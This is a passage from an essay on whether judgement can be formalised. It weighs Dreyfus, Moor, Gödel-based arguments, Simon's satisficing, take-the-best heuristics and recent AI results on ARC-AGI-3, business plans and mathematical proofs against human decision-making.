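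As an argument against formal procedures, this assumes that experts rely on knowledge they can't state and that a program contains only what somebody has stated. The second assumption is true of MYCIN but false of programs that learn, such as Samuel's.

Learning requires examples, and usually some indication of which ones turned out well. A parole board with 20,000 old cases can supply them. A minister deciding whether to go to war has only a handful of earlier wars to go on, none much like this one, so the argument from tacit skill is stronger in that case.

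A language model's progress on physical skills, which might seem the hardest for it to acquire, counts against the idea that somebody must put a skill into words before a machine can have it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test that uses a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. The improvement reportedly extends to tasks that Anthropic never explicitly trained the model to do. However, the article relies heavily on the company's own announcement, and controlling a simulated robot is far from having a surgeon's skill.

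Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that any situation contains countless facts, and that people have to see which ones matter before they can apply a rule. A rule for picking out the relevant facts would face the same problem. Dreyfus thought skilled people see a situation as a whole, with the important features already standing out, before they apply any rule.

The law professor J. C. Smith, who opposed the idea of computers as judges, gives a good example of this in the sign "USED FOOD EQUIPMENT FOR SALE". Grammar allows "used" to describe the food, but readers generally apply it to the equipment without thinking. Smith attributes this to people calling equipment "used" far more often than food. A program can learn that difference in frequency from text.

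Moor agreed with Dreyfus that people usually recognise what matters in a situation, even an ambiguous one, without being aware of any analysis, and that the computers of 1979 could not. But he denied that this made the ability unprogrammable, because what looks lawless at one level "may be perfectly lawlike at another". Polanyi's cyclist, for example, follows a formula that she doesn't know. Moor also cited DENDRAL, a program that chose the molecular structure that best explained a set of laboratory measurements. For certain families of molecules, DENDRAL was as expert as the best chemists at choosing a scientific hypothesis, a task that might seem impossible to program, but in most of chemistry computers were novices or worse.

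Moor's reply shows only that Dreyfus hadn't proved his conclusion. Similarly, Hill (2026) says in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that classic studies of organisational politics don't establish that executives' judgement is wholly non-computational, though they do show that politics shapes strategic decisions.

Predictions by Dreyfus and those on his side have fared badly. Dreyfus thought significant further progress in artificial intelligence extremely unlikely. J. C. Smith observed in 1998 that no computer could manage language as well as a two-year-old, and Byers and Schleifer were convinced in 2010 that programmers would never simulate human linguistic competence, because no machine would have a young child's experiences. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc severely criticise language models in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*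 (2025), yet they accept that the best ones now routinely pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation.

Dreyfus adjusted his position in the 1992 edition of his book, where he accepted that networks which learn from examples avoid the difficulty of writing everything down as rules. But he doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it shared their needs and had a body like theirs.

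### The halting problem and Gödel's theorem

A separate argument is that no program can settle certain mathematical questions in every case. The best-known result, which Alan Turing proved in 1936, is that no program can determine for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could do this. Then one could build a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong about D and can't exist.

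This limits programs, but it supports the case for human judgement only if people can do better. Moor answers that the limit seems to apply to people as well. He adds that computers, though not infallible, would probably be better than people at deciding whether complicated programs would stop.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in two books published in 1989 and 1994, argued that people *can* do better. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take any consistent system of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic and that a program could work through. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". The system can't prove G if it is consistent, which means that G is true. Lucas's argument then runs as follows:

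1. If a person's mathematical ability is the working of a program, some formal system F proves exactly what that person can establish.
2. If F is consistent, it can't prove its own sentence G.
3. The person can see that G is true.
4. So the person can establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts the first premise.

Hilary Putnam had already given the standard reply, which targets the third premise. The person can see only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, she must also know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to describe everything she could ever establish in mathematics, so it would be enormously complicated, and she may have no way of checking it. She may not even be consistent herself, since mathematicians make mistakes. In a later version of the argument, Penrose concludes more carefully that mathematicians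 don't rely on any procedure they could know to be sound. Even if he is right, they could be relying on a procedure that they can't recognise as their own.

Even if Lucas were right, his argument would matter very little for parole decisions. Gödel's and Turing's theorems concern questions with infinitely many instances, whereas a parole board's files have a limited length, so only finitely many are possible. Some table therefore pairs each possible file with the right decision, assuming there is one, and a computer could look up the answer. Nobody knows what to put in the table, but not because of these theorems.

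J. C. Smith makes a related mistake when he takes the Church–Turing thesis to mean that human and machine intelligence are essentially equivalent. As Moor states it, the thesis is about which functions an algorithm can compute, so someone can accept it and still doubt that minds work by algorithms.

Byers and Schleifer offer a looser argument. They claim that mathematics grows out of paradoxes about ideas such as infinity and randomness, while algorithms work only where everything is consistent. This again confuses two levels, because a language model's arithmetic is consistent even when the text it produces contradicts itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks. If so, a program can do at least some of the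 mathematics that mathematicians care about most.

### Reckoning and caring

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gave a newer form of this position in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished *reckoning*, the calculation that computers excel at, from *judgment*, which is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He expected reckoning to transform human life, but thought that no existing approach to artificial intelligence would lead to judgment. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the book at length in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*.

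His reason is that a system that represents a chair must be able to represent it wrongly, and must also care whether it has. Computers represent things in ways that matter only to their users. In his phrase, the computers themselves "don't give a damn." *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) applies this argument to ChatGPT, which can find patterns in data and aim at consistency but, on that account, has no perspective of its own and no notion of truth.

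J. C. Smith had earlier used the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work to make a similar point about emotion. Damasio described patients with damage to the emotional parts of the brain who could still work out the best plan but did not act on it. This is good evidence that people need emotion to act, but weak evidence that machines do, since a chess program plays the move it selects without any feeling about the result.

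Cantwell Smith's view contains two claims that are easy to run together. One is that a system with no stake in the world will perform badly outside the situations its makers prepared it for. The other is that such a system isn't judging at all, however well it performs. The claim about performance can be tested. No test result could refute the other, but its defenders then owe an explanation of why a prisoner should prefer a worse decision by someone who cares to a better one by something that doesn't. (Joseph Weizenbaum's objection, that computers ought not to judge people even when they can, is a moral one about who may decide.)

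Having a stake doesn't guarantee care, either. A lawyer who commented on Mitchell's essay complains of court documents that cite cases invented by AI, and of attorneys who didn't bother to check them, even though those attorneys had clients and reputations to lose.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues defend the claim about performance by describing how a language model works. The model uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next word or word-fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. They compare this to a random walk across a network of words. On their account, nothing in the walk separates true continuations from false ones, so a false statement isn't a malfunction, and a bigger model produces text that is more plausible but no closer to the facts. They conclude that language models don't form beliefs or models of the world. They also warn that a model may treat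 a threat in a transcript, such as "say that again and see what happens", as a neutral remark, because the transcript leaves out the speaker's voice and face.

The account of the output is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The probabilities at each step depend on all the preceding text, and calling the result a walk doesn't explain how the model computes them. We could describe a grandmaster's games as a walk from position to position, with a probability for each move, without learning whether she understands chess.

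Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, also resists the inference, although critics have often cited him in support of it. He had written that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. By this he meant the mathematical function alone, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot, and he rejects the reductionist conclusions that readers drew. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that adding search, tools and memory makes a system more convincing but doesn't give it more knowledge. Whether that is true depends on how well such systems answer questions whose answers aren't in their training text.

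### Unfamiliar puzzles

Mitchell borrows an image for this from a paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues. In a Sesame Street book, Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. After many rooms of labelled objects he finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Mitchell thinks AI still can't deal reliably with what is behind that door.

The ARC Prize Foundation designed the ARC-AGI-3 test to measure how well a system copes with the unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test as a set of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The program gets a few controls and learns only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, though they assume some basic ideas, such as that objects persist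 and bump into each other. The foundation keeps the scoring games private and deliberately made them unlike the public examples.

The score measures how quickly a program learns as well as whether it wins. If a fairly good human player finishes a level in h actions and the program takes a actions, the program's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the human. Taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and the testers stop a program that takes five times as many. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a program that matches the human on three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five levels with twice the human's actions scores only 25%. The overall figure is therefore not the percentage of games solved.

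An average person might well fail some of the games, even though the foundation states that humans can solve 100% of them. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it. Many games had six or more successful players.

In March 2026 the best system on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. This set-up gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. Astra scored 99.9% with a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. There, at its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines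 even after machines could solve the games.

Poor memory explains part of the earlier failure. In July OpenAI found that preserving reasoning and condensing histories tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, but Astra's two scores support the same conclusion. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had to rely on brief notes might also seem to lack judgement.

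Astra's notes are hard to reconcile with the argument of Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. In a separate trial that allowed it to write code, it built working models of one game and a program to check their predictions against what happened. This seems to be a model of a small world. The result fits part of Dreyfus's view, because Astra started with no rules and had to discover what mattered before it could write any down. But Dreyfus thought the ability to do this could not be programmed.

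The games are much simpler than most decisions people argue about. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and the game determines whether the player has won. Nobody in them lies, gets hurt or has goals that conflict with someone else's. ARC Prize says the test does not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

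The games may also have been less unfamiliar than intended, because a developer could train a model on thousands of home-made games of the same general kind. The foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, perhaps unintentionally, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours without being told it. Keeping the new games private and unlike the public ones reduces this risk without removing it.

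### The claim that survives

The arguments show that judgement cannot be reduced to stated rules, because nobody can write a manual that settles every question about its own application, and experts can't put everything they know into one. An experiment with the earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, illustrates how such rules can fail. The foundation hired researchers to devise aids for a few of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tried the aids on the rest. A strategy that people had worked out in advance raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it didn't fit another game and left the score there at 0.0%.

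These arguments don't show that a program can't do what an experienced person does. The regress ends in trained ability, which programs can also have, and they can learn tacit skill from examples. The mathematical limits seem to apply to people as well as programs. Programs may still judge badly in some field, such as comforting the bereaved or negotiating a ceasefire, but someone would have to show it for that field. Cantwell Smith's requirement that a judge must care is still defensible as a view about what judgement is, but it has become less plausible as a prediction about performance, at least for tasks with a definite goal.

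A board that replaces its manual with a learned program moves unstated judgement into the program, where it may be as hard to explain as an old officer's hunch about the man who dragged his friend out of a fight. The board can still record how often the program and the officer are each right about reoffending. The minister deciding on war has almost no such record, and a program that advised him would have almost none either.

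## The case for sound search and new options: procedural and creative views of deciding

A minister deciding whether to go to war has neither a record of similar cases nor a complete list of options. If he considers only invading and doing nothing, even a perfect comparison of the two will miss a settlement that a better search would have found.

Eight to Late's *Why deliberation trumps standard decision-making methods*, a blog post from 2011, describes the textbook decision method as four steps: identify the options, develop criteria, rate the options against the criteria, and select the top one. Many people trained in this method drop it for serious decisions, as Kay's professor did. According to Tim van Gelder, whose article the post summarises, they argue the options through instead. He admits that arguing has faults too, such as overconfidence and groupthink.

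Herbert Simon objected that the method leaves out the time and effort needed to find and compare options. The economists G. L. S. Shackle and James Buchanan, and the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, thought it starts too late, because the most valuable step is often to create an option or aim that nobody had listed.

### Simon's searcher

In a 1976 essay, Simon distinguished two ways in which a decision can be rational. It is *substantively rational* if the chosen option is the right one for the chooser's goals in the circumstances, and *procedurally rational* if it comes from appropriate deliberation. A doctor who tests for the likely diseases and treats the one the results indicate has decided well in the procedural sense, even if the patient turns out to have something much rarer. Picking the right drug by luck would not be procedurally rational.

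Simon thought people often can't apply the substantive standard. Claude Shannon estimated there are about 10^120 possible games of chess, too many for a player to work out the best move in most positions. Her coach can still tell whether she looked at the obvious replies before moving.

Simon's alternative to finding the best option is *satisficing*, which *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) describes as trying out alternatives until one is good enough. In Simon's 1955 example, a man selling his house sets an acceptance price each day and takes an offer only if it beats that price.

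Suppose a parole officer is looking for a hostel for a prisoner who is about to leave. Each hostel would suit the man to a degree between 10 and 100, in steps of ten, and every score is equally likely. The officer learns a hostel's score only by making an enquiry, which costs him the equivalent of 5 points in time. He takes the first hostel that reaches a level he has set. If a share s of hostels reach it, he will need 1/s enquiries on average, so his average result is

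(average score of the acceptable hostels) − 5/s.

| Level he sets | Share of hostels that reach it | Average score | Average enquiries | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (takes the first) | 100% | 55 | 1 | 50.0 |
| 60 | 50% | 80 | 2 | 70.0 |
| 70 | 40% | 85 | 2.5 | 72.5 |
| 80 | 30% | 90 | 3.3 | 73.3 |
| 90 | 20% | 95 | 5 | 70.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 50.0 |

Holding out for a perfect hostel is no better than taking the first one. The textbook method of listing ten hostels and comparing them all is worse than either. The best of ten would score about 95 on average, but the enquiries would take off 50 points, leaving 45. The exact score at which one accepts a hostel matters little, since any threshold from 60 to 90 gives a result within 3.3 points of the best.

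Economists reply, with an argument George Stigler worked out in 1961, that the officer who stops at 80 is simply optimising once the cost of searching is part of the problem. That is true of this example, but only because the officer knows how the scores are spread. Simon's searcher usually doesn't. He starts with some level, then raises it when good options are easy to find and lowers it when they aren't. Suppose the officer begins by insisting on 100 and lowers his level by ten after each disappointment. On average, he will make 3.7 enquiries and end with a result of 68.4, only about five points below the best he could have done with full knowledge.

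In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon also distinguished *programmed* from *unprogrammed* decisions. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is routine and the organisation has a definite procedure for it, such as reordering stationery when stocks run low. It is unprogrammed if it is new, has no settled structure, or matters so much that it needs its own treatment. Simon thought executives spend much of their time noticing that something needs a decision, even more designing possible courses of action, and only a little choosing between them.

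He didn't conclude that unprogrammed decisions were beyond computers, since he expected successors of the Logic Theorist to handle them too.

### Take-the-best

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues looked for simple rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, that work well in particular settings. The best known, which he published with Daniel Goldstein in 1996, is *take-the-best*. It answers questions about which of two things has more of something, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The steps are:

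1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one.
2. If you have heard of both, check the most reliable cue, such as whether a city is the national capital.
3. If one city has the cue and the other doesn't, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise check the next most reliable cue, and carry on down the list.
5. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

A cue's reliability is the proportion of correct answers among the pairs it separates. If having a football team in the top league separates 50 pairs of cities, and the city with the team is larger in 43 of them, the cue's reliability is 43/50, or 0.86. Once a cue has separated two cities, cues further down the list can't change the answer. A city that hosts big trade fairs is judged larger than one that doesn't, even if the second city has a university, a football team and a state parliament.

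In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 real data sets. The questions included which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, which of two professors earned more and which of two houses sold for more. The researchers compared the rule with multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit the known cases, and with the equal-weight formulas that Dawes had defended. They trained each method on half of the cases in a data set, then checked how often it was right about pairs from that half and about pairs from the other half.

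| Method | Average cues checked | Right on old cases | Right on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the old cases best but predicted the new ones worst. Take-the-best predicted the new ones most accurately, using less than a third of the information. However, its margin over regression was only three percentage points, and the test put regression at a slight disadvantage because reducing numerical cues to yes or no removed detail that regression could have used.

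### Why ignoring information can help

A prediction rule that learns from past cases can go wrong in two ways. It may be too simple to follow the real pattern, so that it would be off target even on average. Statisticians call this error *bias*. Or it may follow accidents in the cases it happened to learn from, so that another batch of cases would have produced a noticeably different rule. They call this *variance*. Leaving aside the part of the outcome that no rule could predict, the average squared error is

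bias² + variance.

Suppose a complicated rule has no bias and a variance of 9, and a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives an error of 9 for the complicated rule and 5 for the simple one. With four times as many cases to learn from, the variances would fall to about a quarter, and the errors would be about 2.25 for the complicated rule and 4.25 for the simple one. Ignoring information therefore helps most when cases are scarce, and a board with 20,000 files has less reason to do it than a board with 50.

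Ignoring the later cues sometimes makes no difference to the choice. If three yes-or-no cues should be weighted 4, 2 and 1, the second and third together can never outweigh the first, so take-the-best and the weighted sum always choose the same city whenever a cue separates the pair.

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised the general lesson in 2018. They showed mathematically that take-the-best and ordinary regression are the two ends of a range of methods, which differ in how closely they fit the data. Methods in between, which kept every cue but reduced its influence, did better than either end in all their simulations. This suggests that take-the-best beats regression because regression fits a small sample too closely, and that discarding cues is a crude remedy, though still a useful one for someone without a computer.

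These arguments don't favour unaided judgement over formulas. Apart from the guess at the end, take-the-best is a mechanical procedure that a clerk could apply. Lee Green and David Mehr built something similar for a Michigan hospital, whose doctors were sending too many patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit. A patient went there if his electrocardiogram showed a particular change. Otherwise, he went to an ordinary bed unless chest pain was his main complaint. If it was, the doctor checked a short list of other signs, and any one of them was enough for coronary care. Meehl would not have objected to this procedure. Gigerenzer and Simon oppose the assumption that a good procedure must weigh everything and find the best option.

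### Options and aims that nobody listed

An officer can search for a hostel only if hostels exist and he already knows he wants one. The creative view concerns the earlier step of thinking of the option. The parole board described earlier, with losses of 1 and 9, would hold a prisoner whose chance of reoffending is 0.15, at an expected loss of 0.85. Suppose someone proposes release to a supervised hostel, which would cut the chance to 0.05. Even if the board counts the restrictions on the man as a loss of 0.2, the expected loss is 0.05 × 9 + 0.2, or 0.65. Thinking of the hostel improves the result more than a better forecast on the same side of the threshold could, because with that forecast the board would still hold him.

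Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) gives a method for coming up with such ideas. He says most people start from the options in front of them and only then ask what they want. He would have them first list their objectives and ask why each one matters, until they reach aims that matter in themselves. Then they go back through the list and ask what might achieve each aim better. A board that wants to prevent new victims, and asks what else would do that, is likely to think of hostels fairly soon.

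People seem to need help identifying their objectives. In 2008 Keeney published experiments with Samuel Bond and Kurt Carlson in which participants listed their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, then picked out the relevant ones from a longer list. Their own lists had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as theirs, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of. People may also construct their preferences while deciding, which is a separate difficulty. Keeney does not object to formulas, and is happy to use a utility function to compare the new options once they are on the list.

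Shackle argued from the 1940s onwards that people choose among futures they have imagined, and that they can always imagine another. Probabilities suit a complete list of outcomes, because they have to add up to 1. If a manager gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and then thinks of a fourth, she can give it a probability only by taking some from the first three, although she has no new evidence against them. Shackle proposed that people instead judge how much each outcome would surprise them. Several rival outcomes can all be wholly unsurprising, and adding another does not change how surprising the others would be. The manager could avoid the problem with probabilities by reserving some for "something else", but nobody can say how good or bad something else would be.

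In *Natural and Artifactual Man* (1979), Buchanan made a similar argument about the chooser. He argued that people partly make themselves, and want liberty so that they can become who they wish to be. A student who takes up medicine at eighteen acts on her current preferences, but she also chooses to acquire a doctor's preferences, which she can't yet fully know. On this view, a program has no finished utility function to maximise. This is a real objection to automating a career choice, but it has little force against automating stationery orders.

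### Felin and Holweg's argument about AI

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, turn the creative view into an argument about machines. In outline:

1. A language model learns from what people have already written, so its output reflects what people already know.
2. A system of this kind proportions its beliefs to the available data.
3. New knowledge often begins with a belief that goes beyond the data or against it, a mismatch that they call "data-belief asymmetry".
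4. People can hold such beliefs because they have theories about causes. A theory tells them which data matter and which experiments would produce new data.
5. So AI can't supply the forward-looking theories that decisions under uncertainty need.

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds, and concluded that people would never fly. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb agreed. Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896. Nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903, Samuel Langley failed in front of a large audience, and the *New York Times* guessed that success would take between one million and ten million years. Felin and Holweg say that no rational person who went by the evidence should have believed that people would fly.

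The example supports their case less than they want. They concede that they picked it because the stubborn believers turned out to be right, and inventors of perpetual-motion machines have been just as stubborn. The evidence was also more mixed than LeConte's point about birds suggests. Lilienthal had made many successful glides before he died, and the Wrights studied his data and tested wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. At first the Wrights believed more than the evidence supported, and then they gathered more. Nothing in steps 1 to 4 explains why a program that can run tests couldn't do the same.

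Felin and Holweg also flatly claim that a language model can't generate new knowledge or solve new problems, and this claim can be checked empirically.

### Language models and business plans

Csaszar and colleagues tried it with ten business plans from applicants to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives new firms money and advice. The accelerator had accepted five of the ten applicants. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, each founder's description of the problem that the firm would solve, and had it write the rest of the plan. They also corrected the spelling and grammar in the founders' own plans, so that cleaner writing wouldn't give the model's plans an advantage. 250 people with investing experience each assessed ten plans without knowing who or what had written them.

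The investors rated the model's plans slightly higher than the founders', by 0.14 of a standard deviation. They recommended 57% of the founders' plans for the accelerator and were five percentage points more likely to recommend the model's. The whole advantage came from comparisons with founders the accelerator had rejected. The model's plans did about as well as those of the successful applicants.

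This result counts against the view that a model can only produce feeble imitations, but it leaves much of Felin and Holweg's case unanswered. Each founder had already noticed a problem worth solving, which on the creative view is the hard part. Nobody built the firms, so the investors judged only how promising the plans looked, and a plan might appeal to investors because it resembles earlier successes.

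*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, compares forecasts by language models and people with real outcomes. It uses 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter and had launched after the models' training ended. The models and people predicted which project in each pair would raise more. The best model ranked about 79% of the pairs correctly, and the best human forecaster about 60%. The result extends Meehl's case to a kind of judgement that had looked hard to formalise. It is only weak evidence about invention, because people had thought of all 30 projects.

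*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a journal's special issue on the subject, accepts that current models rival experienced professionals at generating plausible options, especially for new firms, but are still weak at reasoning about causes.

### Open problems in mathematics

The clearest evidence against Felin and Holweg's empirical claim comes from mathematics in the autumn of 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its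 main mathematical library certified the proof within about a day, using several independent checking programs. They also certified that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, which matters because a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass.

According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

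OpenAI's results have had more uneven checking. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covers OpenAI's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". A Cambridge team later found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the team's leader, Anders Hansen, still thinks the code solves the problem.

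In October OpenAI released 722 papers at once. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. In November a committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. OpenAI had chosen the committee, and HeadTopics' *OpenAI's 'shepherds' affirm blockbuster physics result* quotes the members as saying they used the company's own model to help digest the code.

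The Riemann proof alone refutes the claim that a language model can't help to solve a new problem. A defender of Felin and Holweg could say that the ideas were not really new. The number theorist Ana Caraiani regards the Riemann proof as largely a triumph of human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The Yang–Mills proof likewise extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten guesses that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. But the Wright brothers relied on Lilienthal's work in the same way, and hardly anyone thinks the aeroplane was unoriginal for that reason.

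A more specific doubt about Navier–Stokes is whether the model learned from mathematicians working on closely related results, who had spent months using OpenAI's products, including with unpublished drafts. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) finds no evidence that it did. OpenAI denies looking at their work, though it said at first that it couldn't rule out some benefit from anonymised usage data.

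Another possible defence is that people set all these problems. But people had also wanted to fly for centuries, so by Felin and Holweg's own example, a new solution to an old problem counts as new knowledge. OpenAI has even claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture widely accepted by experts about how fast any program can solve certain problems. In early November, though, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the disproof as unconfirmed.

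It is less clear whether these systems can tell which ideas are worth having. In a long OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams came across a step that would by itself settle a question open since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced it, and Zamir doesn't know whether anyone at the company had noticed it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* stresses that nobody has yet fully verified the step. If the step is correct, a machine produced a valuable idea, but it took two people who knew the field to recognise its value.

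### Why mathematics is the easier case

A mathematician can reject bad ideas with little effort and near certainty. Suppose a system produces 1,000 ideas, of which one is good. A proof checker rejects the other 999, and the failures harm nobody. If the ideas are instead business plans, an experienced investor might approve the good one but also one in twenty of the bad ones. He would then approve about 50 bad plans, and only about 2% of the plans he approved would be good.

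More judges help only if they make different mistakes. If every plan needed approval from two independent judges, two or three bad plans would get through. If it needed approval from nine, almost none would. But Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, cites a study in which nine leading language models acted as judges, and their combined verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. Hill argues more broadly that plausible proposals have become easy to produce, but deciding which ones deserve commitment is still hard.

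The abstract of *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that firms will hand over strategic tasks to AI where they can best measure its performance, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Mathematics fits that prediction because a computer can check the answer even when the reasoning is very deep. The success of a new drug policy is much harder to measure. A government can try the policy only once under the same conditions, the results may take ten years to appear, and people who disagree about its purpose will also disagree about whether it worked.

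## The case for testing decision procedures by experiment

In the 1970s, enthusiasts for artificial intelligence and critics such as Dreyfus both claimed to know how well computers would eventually decide. Moor thought neither side had the evidence. He argued that how well a computer does a given intellectual task is essentially an empirical matter, that people can gather evidence about it, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match human beings.

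Moor regarded this as common sense, but in his view it means that people who let a computer decide can't justify the decision with "the computer says so" unless someone has rigorously tested the computer at that kind of decision. He imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only worked out which 20% of the staff have the least seniority.

### Records and reasons

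Moor suggests two kinds of evidence, the record of past decisions and the reasons offered for them. How much each counts depends on the standards for the decision. Standards are *clear* if every decision is plainly right or wrong. A bet on a horse, for example, either wins or loses, so a bettor's record matters far more than his explanations.

Standards are *fuzzy* if many decisions are hard to mark as right or wrong, as with choosing a career. Nobody can count a professor's correct and incorrect grades, but a colleague can read his reasons for them and judge whether they are good. Most decisions fall between these and decisions that are easy to mark. MYCIN's did, because experts sometimes disagree about the right treatment. A doctor who doubted one of its recommendations could check the reasoning behind it. Moor adds that looking inside the program can help, especially if it can't explain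 its decisions. But this is unnecessary if the program's record is good enough, just as people trust a surgeon without knowing how her mind works.

Stated reasons are weaker evidence than Moor suggests, because they may not be what led to the decision. In 1968 Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer gave nine radiologists 96 descriptions of stomach ulcers, each with a different combination of the seven signs of cancer they had learned to look for. Only two radiologists' ratings showed evidence of using all seven signs, and one radiologist seemed to use just two. A language model can write a fluent justification for either side of a case. A better check on a stated reason is to change the fact it mentions and see whether the decision changes.

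Researchers have used four main designs to collect evidence about decision procedures. They compare two procedures on the same past cases, simulate cases, fit a model to one person's choices, or randomly assign each case to a procedure.

### Comparing procedures on past cases

Most of the evidence for Meehl's view comes from comparisons on past cases, as do the tests of take-the-best. Such comparisons are cheap and harm nobody, but they can mislead when the people being compared weigh errors differently. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, illustrate this with doctors who try to identify risky pregnancies. A doctor's *true positive rate* is the share of risky pregnancies that she flags, and her *false positive rate* is the share of normal pregnancies that she flags.

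Suppose one doctor rarely raises an alarm, flagging 20% of risky pregnancies and 4% of normal ones. Another is more worried about missing a case, and flags 80% and 64%. Suppose also that a program's true positive rate is always the square root of its false positive rate. The program is then exactly as good as the doctors at telling the cases apart, and could match either of them with a change of threshold. On average, the two doctors flag 34% of normal pregnancies and 50% of risky ones. If the program also flags 34% of normal pregnancies, it will catch about 58% of risky ones. It looks better than the doctors, although they and the program differ only in how false alarms are weighed against missed cases.

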